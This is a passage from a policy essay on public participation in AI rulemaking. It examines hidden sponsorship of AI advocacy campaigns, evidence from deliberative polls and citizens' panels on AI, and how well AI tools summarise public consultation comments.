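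The coalition's website did not mention OpenAI either. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises a local television report that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, as if the coalition had existed without OpenAI.

The funding became widely known on 1 April, when the Standard published its investigation. Two of the 14 organisations the coalition had listed as members resigned after learning of OpenAI's involvement, and a third said it first heard of the connection when the newspaper called. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin of the children's group Fairplay had refused to join once he discovered the connection. One nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading".

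OpenAI had not commented by the time Gizmodo published *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. The only reply to the Standard appears in *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, a French summary of the investigation. Coalition members and an OpenAI executive said they were fighting for the country's strictest law on children's AI safety. That may well have been their aim, but it doesn't explain why the emails left out the funder.

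Headlines that called the funding secret exaggerated, because OpenAI had announced its support and its sponsorship was on file with the state. But a busy nonprofit shouldn't have to search election records to find out who is asking for its endorsement. The two resignations and Golin's refusal show that the sponsor's identity mattered to some of the groups. The most useful evidence is that OpenAI signed the filing before the campaign sent the emails, so it was already a sponsor when they left it out. The filing doesn't show whether OpenAI or one of its contractors made that decision.

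Gizmodo also points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heads another company that sells age verification. This is a reason to look closely at the age-checking clause, but it doesn't prove that he supported the measure for profit.

OpenAI later lobbied on the same subject in its own name. In September, California enacted a chatbot safety law, Adam's Law, which makes chatbot companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harm. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that O'Leary negotiated with the bill's authors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. The privacy group EPIC (2026) had objected that OpenAI's ballot measure would limit families' ability to sue. Legislators negotiating openly with OpenAI could ask it about that objection, but a group that had received one of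 the coalition's emails might not have known to ask.

### Paid influencers

In May 2026 WIRED reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI is a threat. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, the reporter, Taylor Lorenz, knew about the campaign because someone had offered her money to join it. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, also described its purpose. Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from an opponent of the campaign, adds that the vendors sought out "left-of-center" influencers and that the adverts were undisclosed.

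This is good evidence that the offers were real and that the agency was working for Build American AI. It doesn't show how many influencers accepted, or how many of their viewers changed their minds. A constituent who wrote to Congress after watching one of the videos would be sincere, but she might have judged the warning differently if she had known who paid for it.

OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no funding or other support. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company has never donated to a super PAC, and that groups should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigning).

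Federal records on the super PAC are consistent with this. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that $25 million came from Greg Brockman and his wife, and another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

Build American AI doesn't publish its donors, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's denial that it funds the group. Obsolete reports that the group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, and that OpenAI denied it again. Leamer may have had inside knowledge, or he may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's money.

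A company can also influence a campaign without funding it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane helped set up the super PAC Leading the Future, though he says he is not involved in its daily decisions. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, has suggested that Lehane could still shut it down in its current form. That power would be a sign of control regardless of who funded the super PAC, but Page presented the claim as his understanding and asked for corrections.

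AI safety groups pay influencers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects. ControlAI paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. The collaboration's reach therefore mostly reflects the creator's existing audience. Viewers need to know about these payments as much as about Build American AI's.

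### The Acutus news site

Acutus was an anonymous news site that published 94 articles in less than four months. In April 2026, someone using the name Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, to ask for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. Calvin found the email odd and passed it to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a watchdog critical of OpenAI.

In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reports that a detection program flagged 69% of the articles on Acutus as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but he also had much stronger evidence. The site's public code contained a form with a "Generate Story Draft" button and instructions for an "AI interviewer". Its records showed that it had published 42 articles that its automated reviewer had marked as needing revision. At least one professor had answered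 Acutus's questions believing he was helping independent journalists.

It is much less certain who was behind the site. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus, had written or reposted two of them. Many of the site's articles favoured interests on Novus's client list, which included Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive had co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. Johnston concluded that Leading the Future "appears to be funding" the site.

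His theory requires four things to be true: Novus ran Acutus, Targeted Victory hired Novus for this work, the work was for Leading the Future, and Leading the Future knew about it. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Futurism was right to say that the connection was not conclusive evidence.

Leading the Future's reply made part of the theory more likely. The super PAC said it had not known of the platform, that a contractor seemed to have used it without permission, and that it had stopped working with the contractor. By its own account, then, someone it paid had probably used Acutus, but nobody has shown that its leaders asked for or knew about this. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) leaves open whether the denial is true or damage control. Acutus has published nothing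 since Johnston's report.

### The "John Doomer" account

Obsolete reports that Lorenz and Johnston also connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to take opposite sides on AI. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and used violent language. One of its posts showed an assault rifle two weeks before someone attacked Altman's home. If opponents of regulation ran that account, they were fabricating evidence that their critics were dangerous.

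The accusation is more serious than the one about Acutus, but the public evidence for it is weaker. The headline of Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presents the funding as fact. The article itself claims only that the accounts have ties to "people connected to" the super PAC, and that its associates shared the posts. Sharing a post doesn't prove that someone wrote it or paid for it. Neither publication includes a reply from Build American AI or Leading the Future about the accounts. Some weeks before the Tech Oversight Project's article, Lehane had told reporters, "That's not OpenAI."

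Payment records or X's registration data could show who controlled the accounts. Until someone produces them, it is fair to report the connection as an allegation, as QuitGPT does in *Bleeding the Future*, its campaign against the super PAC Leading the Future. The campaign is less careful when it says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, since the donors it names are individuals.

### Accusations against AI safety groups

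OpenAI has also made accusations about hidden sponsors. In 2025 it subpoenaed Encode, which supported California's SB 53, and several other small groups that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional company. It did this during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI. Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting Musk's position, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about a connection.

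The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that O'Leary defended the subpoenas as a way to expose conflicts of interest. Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that the people at Encode "actually care about this". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, published the following year, says OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on the California law, but mentions no finding that a competitor had paid for that work.

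A subpoena is one of the best tools for finding a hidden sponsor because it can produce the contracts and bank records that show who paid for a campaign. But a company can also use one to burden a critic. Answering a subpoena takes lawyers, and a small group may decide that supporting the next safety bill isn't worth the cost. A judge could limit both the expense and the deterrent effect by confining the request to payments from named rivals and excluding the group's discussions with legislators.

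Other critics say that the whole AI safety movement serves its donors or Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who now has his own AI super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative public feeling about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Both men could gain if new rules hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

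Those investments suggest a possible motive, but they don't show that either man decides what the groups say. Some of the groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, which would hurt Anthropic as well as its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees a "real risk" that many advocates are too close to the companies to propose rules that would hurt those companies much. His version of the criticism is easier to test, because a researcher could compare what the groups ask of Anthropic with what they ask of its rivals.

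### What should critics show before they call a campaign manufactured?

Someone who calls a campaign manufactured should be able to show that its organisers concealed the sponsor, that the sponsor controlled the campaign, and that it had little independent support. A campaign that discloses its sponsor is open advocacy. If the sponsor had no control, it may only have funded people who already agreed with it. If many people would have campaigned anyway, the sponsor helped an existing movement, though hiding the money was still deceptive.

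An investigator can judge how much of a campaign's support is independent by asking what would remain if the sponsor stopped paying. For example, WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes how a belief that China pays local activists to oppose data centres has spread among wealthy technology investors despite a lack of evidence. But in a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their own area, and in Monterey Park, a Californian city of 62,000 people, 86% of voters approved a permanent ban. Investigators could still find some foreign money, but it would be a poor explanation for opposition on that scale.

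The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition is harder to classify. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate influence, reviewed its website and told the Standard that it met the classic definition of astroturfing. The emails and website concealed the sponsor, and OpenAI's role as founder and only funder is strong evidence of control. But Common Sense Media had campaigned for children's AI rules before OpenAI joined it, and most listed members did not resign. "Hidden sponsorship" therefore describes the case more accurately than "manufactured support", unless the members turn out to have had no interest of their own in the policies.

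### Should commenters have to name their funders?

An agency could ask every organisation that comments to state who paid for the comment, who funded any research in it, and who provides a large share of the organisation's income. American courts already require similar disclosures. A group that files a friend-of-the-court brief in the Supreme Court must say whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it and name any outsiders who helped pay for it.

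Disclosure would help most with evidence that officials can't easily check. Suppose a small-business association says that an audit rule would cost each of its members $200,000. If the association disclosed that an AI developer paid for the survey behind that figure, officials would know to ask for the questions and the raw answers. Disclosure would matter less for a legal argument, which officials can check by reading the statute.

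Asking people who comment on AI rules to disclose who funded their research might draw objections. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a workplace safety rule on silica dust in 2013, it asked people who submitted studies to disclose who had funded them. Disclosure was voluntary, but a group of senators objected that the request could deter people from commenting and lead officials to prejudge their comments. Officials can reduce the risk of prejudgment by having technical staff assess a study's methods before learning who funded it.

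People have long objected on privacy grounds to making groups disclose their members and donors. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members whose names became known had faced threats and lost jobs. In 2021, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the attorney general. The state was supposed to keep those names confidential, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the reports online. An employee of an AI company who gives $100 to a group that criticises her employer could reasonably fear that a similar mistake would reveal her name.

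The Court has nonetheless upheld disclosure rules for lobbying and election spending, so it might also uphold a narrow rule for commenters. The rule could require organisations to disclose only donors who gave, say, more than $50,000 and more than a tenth of the group's income. Individuals could still comment anonymously, and a group could ask for an exemption if its donors faced threats. The agency should still consider comments that omit this information.

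Sponsors could try to avoid the rule by paying through another nonprofit. Arizona voters approved a law in 2022 to address this problem in election advertising. It requires groups that spend heavily to trace large donations to their original source. An agency could ask for the original source too, although small groups might struggle to find it.

Even a strict disclosure rule for comments would not have protected the groups that OpenAI's coalition emailed, because they had to decide whether to join before anyone filed anything. The rule would also have to cover the invitation. It could require anyone paid to collect endorsements or letters about a proposed law to name the main funder in the body of the message, where the recipient will see it before agreeing.

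## What does deliberation show that mass comment does not?

Even if every comment in a docket is genuine and every sponsor has given its name, the commenters still chose to write. Organisers of a deliberative forum instead invite participants, mostly at random. In a deliberative poll, each participant answers the same private questionnaire before and after the discussion. In a citizens' panel or assembly, a smaller group writes joint proposals, often over several weekends.

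### How a deliberative poll works

In October 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, held a weekend forum on how AI chatbots should behave. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab designed the forum, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

The polling firm YouGov first surveyed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. YouGov assigned 3,974 of them to the forum and the other 1,502 to a control group, which would answer the questions without joining any discussion. In the end 1,545 people took part. A docket has no such step, because nobody invites a cross-section of the public to comment.

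Participants then received a briefing, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Someone who sends a template letter, by contrast, may have read only the campaign's side.

Participants discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and took the group through the opposing arguments. Most commenters write alone, and nobody asks them to consider the best case against their view.

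Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. A docket may likewise contain a developer's cost estimate and a good rebuttal of it, but few commenters will read either.

Finally, participants and the control group answered the questionnaire again. Comments record what people thought when they wrote them, so officials can't tell whether more information would have changed the commenters' minds.

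Because of these differences, the two methods support different claims. An agency can learn from a docket that at least 3,000 people cared enough to object, and why. A good deliberative poll can show that about 60% of a cross-section of adults would accept a rule after studying the trade-offs. Neither result shows that the rule would work.

### Fishkin's case for deliberative polling

James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, developed the method in the late 1980s. Organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries, and it played a part in changes to Mongolia's constitution, according to Democracy Technologies.

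His argument starts from a weakness in ordinary polls. One person's opinion has almost no effect on national policy, so most people sensibly spend their time on other things. They answer pollsters' questions anyway. In an American experiment in the 1970s, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. A poll on how many computing operations should make a model subject to regulation would probably get many equally uninformed answers.

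A participant in a deliberative poll has more reason to learn, because she is one of a few hundred people whose views the organisers have promised to report. Fishkin argues that if the participants start out as a cross-section of the public, their final answers estimate what everyone would think under similarly good conditions. The estimate fails if the participants are unusual, the information is slanted or the discussion distorts their judgement. Some critics also doubt that officials should care what the public would think under conditions most people never experience.

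### Can the organisers steer the result?

Belgium's government held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. The foreign ministry organised it with outside consultancies, and 60 people met in Brussels over three weekends. They considered how AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what European governments and companies should focus on for the next five years.

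Petit and Oleart (2026), who both observed the panel, accuse its organisers in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* of using citizens to make existing policy look legitimate. They point out that the panel's questions took the further development of AI for granted, and that participants got no briefing at the start. The suggested reading included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts contributed, but trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. A moderator cut off a participant who raised Israel's military use of AI.

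Petit and Oleart's most serious finding is that the organisers changed their choice of experts for the last weekend because they thought participants had become too critical of AI. Over the three weekends, participants' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Participants may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have heard too little from one side. The panel had no control group, but even one would not have shown which explanation was right.

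The panel didn't simply endorse existing policy, though. In the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the participants' own text calls AI monopolies a possible danger to democracy and suggests a robot tax to pay for retraining. This is hard to reconcile with Petit and Oleart's description of economic proposals dominated by private investment and low taxes. A statement published by Press Club Brussels also acknowledged a gap between the EU's AI Act and the participants' concerns, especially about deepfakes and the environment.

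Defenders of deliberation reply that opposing sides can approve the briefing and the experts in advance. The Belgian panel had an oversight committee, but it evidently did not prevent the late change. A stronger safeguard would be to run two panels briefed by rival teams. If both panels reached similar conclusions, the briefings would be unlikely to explain them. An open docket has the advantage that commenters who think the agency has asked the wrong question can say so without anyone's permission.

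It is hard to find any rule that changed because of the Belgian panel. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months before the panel began. The organisers hoped to influence the EU's five-year strategic agenda, but they asked for broad "visions" instead of recommendations, partly because technical proposals could soon become outdated. A vision that AI should "help people without replacing them" fits so many policies that its influence would be hard to trace.

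### Are the participants a fair cross-section?

The Belgian panel of 60 people was too small to measure public opinion precisely and was better suited to finding reasons and compromises. Even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for the 393 Americans in Meta's forum.

Refusals are a bigger problem than panel size. Belgium's organisers sent 16,200 invitations and got 1,170 replies (7.2%). From these they chose 60 people with a mix of ages, regions, languages and social backgrounds, deliberately over-representing young people. They did not select for a typical level of interest in AI, and participants rated their interest at 4.2 out of 5 on average before the panel began, probably because people with little interest in AI were less likely to reply.

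The organisers paid each participant €320, provided childcare and offered hotel rooms to those who lived far away. All 60 people who had agreed to come turned up at the start, and only three dropped out. In Meta's forum, about 61% of the people YouGov invited did not take part, though all had expressed interest.

Chang and colleagues looked for signs that this had skewed the sample by comparing participants' first answers with the control group's. The answers were mostly similar, with some exceptions in Germany. For example, participants there gave an average rating of 4.04 to letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalise replies, while the control group gave it 4.98, on a scale up to 10.

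But everyone in the control group had also said they were interested in attending, so the comparison leaves out the two-thirds of YouGov's respondents who weren't interested. YouGov had also recruited all its respondents from people who sign up for surveys. Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative", but this comparison isn't enough to show that.

Self-selection can therefore affect forums as well as dockets. But forum organisers know whom they invited, so they can ask people who declined a few of the same questions and measure how their answers differ from the participants'. An agency reading a docket has no list of the people who decided not to comment.

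### How much did discussion change people's views?

One of the proposals in Meta's forum would have let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them. Opposition among American participants rose from 35.7% to 51.8%, and their average rating of the proposal fell by 0.97 points. The control group's rating also fell, by about 0.37 points, although its members had discussed nothing. To estimate the effect of the forum, researchers subtract one change from the other:

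effect = (participants' change) − (control group's change) = −0.97 − (−0.37) = −0.60

More than a third of the shift would therefore probably have happened without the forum. Answering the first questionnaire may have made people think about the subject, or they may have seen news about it.

Writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) said that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions, but she did not mention the control group. In the full results, Chang and colleagues compare participants with the control group on 36 measures in each of four countries, making 144 comparisons. Of these, 30 showed a statistically significant difference; chance alone would produce about seven. In the United States, four of the 36 did.

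The forum changed some opinions but left most roughly the same. Chang and colleagues point out that stable answers are useful too, because participants kept those views after hearing the arguments against them. By the end, between 78% and 88% of participants in each country favoured letting chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it and could delete their history.

Critics also worry that discussion can push groups to extremes. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two colleagues had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as climate change, with each group drawn from only one city. Afterwards, residents of both cities held more extreme views, and the gap between the two cities' views had widened.

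Those groups contained like-minded people and had no balanced briefing or opposing experts. Deliberative polls mix people with different views and let them answer privately, so nobody has to defend a position in front of the group. In Meta's forum, views generally converged between people who had used chatbots and people who had not. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a Stanford forum on American election rules, Republican support for restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions rose from 35% to 58%, closer to the overall figure of 67%. These results are encouraging evidence that deliberation can reduce polarisation, but a group can also converge on a mistake.

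Meta commissioned the 2023 forum and chose the four countries. Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams were reviewing the findings to help plan future work, but did not name any policy that had changed.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution", a written list of principles for how they should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to find out what the public would put in one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the online platform Polis.

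This was only partly a deliberative forum. Participants could read and vote on each other's statements, but they had no balanced briefing, group discussion or opposing experts. The organisers screened out people who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in pilot tests had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 76% of all participants would agree with it, based on the groups' sizes in the raw data. Its score would be 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, below the effective cut-off of 0.723, so the statement would be left out.

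The scoring protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also removes the disagreements that a regulator may most need to understand. One rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Regulators have to choose between values like these whenever they delay a profitable product for public safety.

The organisers also removed statements they considered irrelevant or impossible to implement, including one that AI should report illegal activity. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists many of these decisions and admits that reasonable people could disagree with them.

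Anthropic trained two small research models, one on each constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and math tests. The clearest change that any of these projects made to a company's products came in 2024, when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models and said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

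Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that Anthropic still decides what the document says. It also argues that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

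### Forums on AI agents and state law

More companies have tried deliberative polling since then. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses if a person had to approve the agent's final action.

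It is unclear whether the companies changed anything as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests the findings confirmed its existing plans. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) summarises the results without naming a product or policy that Meta changed. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes earlier projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A company that pays for a forum can usually choose its subject, and it is unlikely to ask whether it should stop building a product.

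Stanford's October 2025 deliberation was closer to a real legal dispute. Stanford asked people about the Colorado AI Act, the state's 2024 law on automated decisions in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with a separate control group for each.

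Colorado later reworked the law through a working group instead. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* describes how the governor brought together business, education and consumer advocates, who agreed on a replacement after five months. These advocates knew the subject well and could block a bill, whereas legislators could safely ignore a random sample of the public. An agreement among organised interests can still leave out people none of them represent.

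EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals from a 40-member citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, alongside survey answers from 734 residents. Combining the two makes sense because the survey can show how common a concern is and the assembly can work out what to do about it.

There seems to be no published forum yet in which a random sample considered superintelligence or the release of a dangerous frontier model.

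### Is informed opinion still public opinion?

Suppose 70% of a panel supports a rule after a weekend of study, while 40% of the public does. Officials who adopted the rule "because the public wants it" would be wrong about what most people want. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart discuss, calls relying on such panels a "shortcut", because everyone else would have to defer blindly to a few people they never chose.

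Fishkin answers that the panel shows what the public would think if it knew more. He and Bruce Ackerman have also proposed a way to close the gap between the panel's views and the public's. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes their plan for a "Deliberation Day", when the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. No country has tried it, and many people would surely stay at home.

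Lafont's objection is strongest if a panel has the power to decide. It is much weaker if officials treat the panel's conclusions as advice and publish the reasons that changed panelists' minds, since other citizens can then assess those reasons. Officials should also report the results from the control group or an ordinary poll, so that nobody mistakes the panel's final answer for current public opinion.

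### How much risk justifies delaying a model's release?

Xiyue admires citizens' assemblies but argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) that only some questions about AI suit deliberation. The question of when to delay a frontier model is a good example because it mixes technical estimates with value judgements.

Suppose an agency could delay a model by three months for more safety tests. If the developer releases it now, it has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The tests would lead to fixes that cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, so the delay would prevent two deaths on average (0.0002 × 10,000). But the model would also help doctors, and five people would die because of the delay.

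If every death counts equally, the agency should let the developer release the model. But someone who gives extra weight to deaths in a single disaster, which can also destroy hospitals and public order, would accept a delay if:

r × N × w > B

Here, r is how much the delay reduces the chance of disaster, N is the number of people the disaster would kill, and B is the number of lives the delay would cost. The weight w is how much a death in a disaster counts compared with any other death. In this example, w has to be greater than 2.5.

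The formula uses the risk that a delay would remove, not the total risk. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster and three months of tests could not reduce that chance, a three-month delay would only postpone the danger. The agency would have to consider a longer delay or a ban.

| Part of the question | Kind of question | What comments can add | What a panel can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a disaster if the model comes out now? | Technical | Test results and incident records | Very little |
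| How much would three months of tests reduce the risk? | Technical | Testers' experience and evidence about possible fixes | Very little |
| How many lives would the delay cost? | Mostly technical | Medical trials and data on use | Which other losses people think should count |
| How much more should a death in a disaster count? | Value judgement | Arguments, and the views of those who write | How a cross-section weighs it |
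| How cautious should officials be if experts disagree? | Value judgement that depends on technical evidence | Arguments for and against caution | How much caution a cross-section wants |

In a written consultation, an independent tester might show that the tests take three weeks instead of three months, which would reduce the number of lives lost to the delay. A developer might argue that a foreign competitor will soon release a similar model anyway, so the delay would remove less risk than the agency thinks. Officials could check both points. They might also receive 5,000 letters demanding safety first and 8,000 warning against losing to China, but they could not learn from these totals how much weight Californians or Americans in general give to a disaster.

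The agency could recruit a panel of 400 people at random and give them low, middle and high estimates of the risk, with an expert to defend each. The participants should say whether they would accept the delay under each estimate, not vote on which estimate is right. Half of them could read that the chance of disaster is 3 in 10,000, and the other half that the chance of no disaster is 9,997 in 10,000. If the two halves gave very different answers, the wording would be affecting the result.

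Suppose 62% of participants would accept the delay if it reduced the risk by 2 in 10,000, but only 35% would if it reduced the risk by 0.5 in 10,000. If they applied the formula consistently, most would give a disaster death more than 2.5 times the weight of another death, but most would not give it more than 10 times. Both majorities exceed 50% by well over the five-point margin of error for a random sample of 400. Many participants would also have reasons that the formula leaves out and that discussion could bring out, such as a belief that a company has no right to impose even a small risk on people who never agreed to it.

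The panel's answer still wouldn't settle the matter if experts' estimates of the reduction in risk ranged from 0.5 to 10 in 10,000. Most participants would reject the delay at the bottom of that range and presumably accept it at the top, so the decision would depend on the technical dispute. The agency would do best to take written comments first and use the evidence in them to prepare the briefing. It could then publish the panel's results and the briefing with its proposed rule, so that people could challenge the numbers the participants had seen.

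## Can AI systems read the comments or stand in for the public?

An agency can use AI to sort and summarise the comments it has received, to help a group agree on a joint statement, or to simulate what people might say if asked. Sorted comments are still evidence from real people, even if the sorting distorts it, whereas a simulated comment is a model's guess about people who may never have heard of the rule.

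### How AI sorts comments

Consult, a tool built by the British government, is typical of such tools. A model reads all the answers to a question and drafts a list of themes, which officials edit. A model then assigns one or more of these themes to each answer, and officials see how often each theme appears.

Evaluators usually compare the tool's themes with a person's. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the person also chose, and recall is the share of the person's themes that the tool found. The F1 score combines them:

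F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a comment objects that a 24-hour deadline for incident reports is too short and that the reporting form would expose security flaws. A reviewer assigns both themes, but the tool assigns only the first. The tool's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 score is about 0.67.

*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the government's Incubator for AI, tested the team's own tool, Consult, on a consultation about disability benefits. Consult's agreement with a single reviewer averaged 0.816, while agreement between two reviewers averaged 0.710. The team concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process. But the reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, and half of the reviews took 19 seconds or less. A reviewer who accepted all of Consult's themes gave it a perfect score. Two reviewers could change those themes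 in different ways, so they would tend to agree less with each other than with Consult.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) suggests that an AI tool scores much higher when reviewers see its output first. The department's tool scored 0.93 when reviewers started from its output, but 0.75 against analysts who had worked without seeing it. The two tests used different consultations, which may explain some of the gap, but the lower score is still the better guide to how often the tool would agree with an independent reader. The department estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation.

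### How a summary can lose a decisive comment

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments on an incident reporting rule, and one engineer points out that the published form would help thieves steal a model. A tool that classifies the other 9,999 comments correctly but files hers under "reporting burden" is 99.99% accurate. Yet her comment may be the one that should change the rule, and the agency has a legal duty to answer it.

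Accuracy tests can easily miss this problem. When the Consult team checked whether the tool changed the ranking of themes, it left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. Reviewers also found that 4.5% of answers, about 3,200 of 70,738, made a point that fitted no theme on the list. The team reasonably took this as reassurance that the list was missing no common theme, but someone would have to read those 3,200 answers to find out whether it was missing an important rare one.

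AI can also find rare points that people miss. The transport department's guidance recommends that analysts build their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. A point that appears once in 10,000 comments has at most a 2% chance of being in that sample, though staff may notice it later. The department's tool reads every response and lists rare themes separately.

Different models can also organise the same comments differently. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 91–96% of the time. When they named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments. When they chose from a list of 17 categories from nutrition researchers, all four agreed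 on 29.9%.

Some of these disagreements were slight, but others could affect what officials do. A convenience store worker wrote that the rule would make perishable food go to waste. One model labelled the argument "inventory waste" and another "small store burden". An official who saw the first label might consider relaxing the rule for perishable food, while one who saw the second might conclude only that small shops dislike the rule.

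The support-or-oppose score was also a poor guide for choosing a model. Mistral's model had the best average on that task when it could name arguments freely, but the worst accuracy on themes when it used the fixed list, at 41% compared with 70% for Google's model. Najera and colleagues recommend sending comments to a human reader when models disagree. In their test, someone would have had to read about 880 of the 1,260 comments even with the fixed list, so the agency would have saved little work.

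Quotations make a summary easier to check. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 4,322 submissions on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. The model had to copy a passage from the submission to support each topic it found, and 99.1% of the quotations matched the source. It could also add topics to its list of seven, and it found concerns about age verification and digital ownership that a fixed list would have missed.

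Officials can use the quotations to catch invented points, but not omitted ones. Before passing a long attachment to the model, the software scored each paragraph and could skip those with low scores. Digits lowered the score, so the software might have skipped a table of compliance costs, which is some of the best evidence a company can supply. But it kept a record of what it skipped, so officials could check.

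### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

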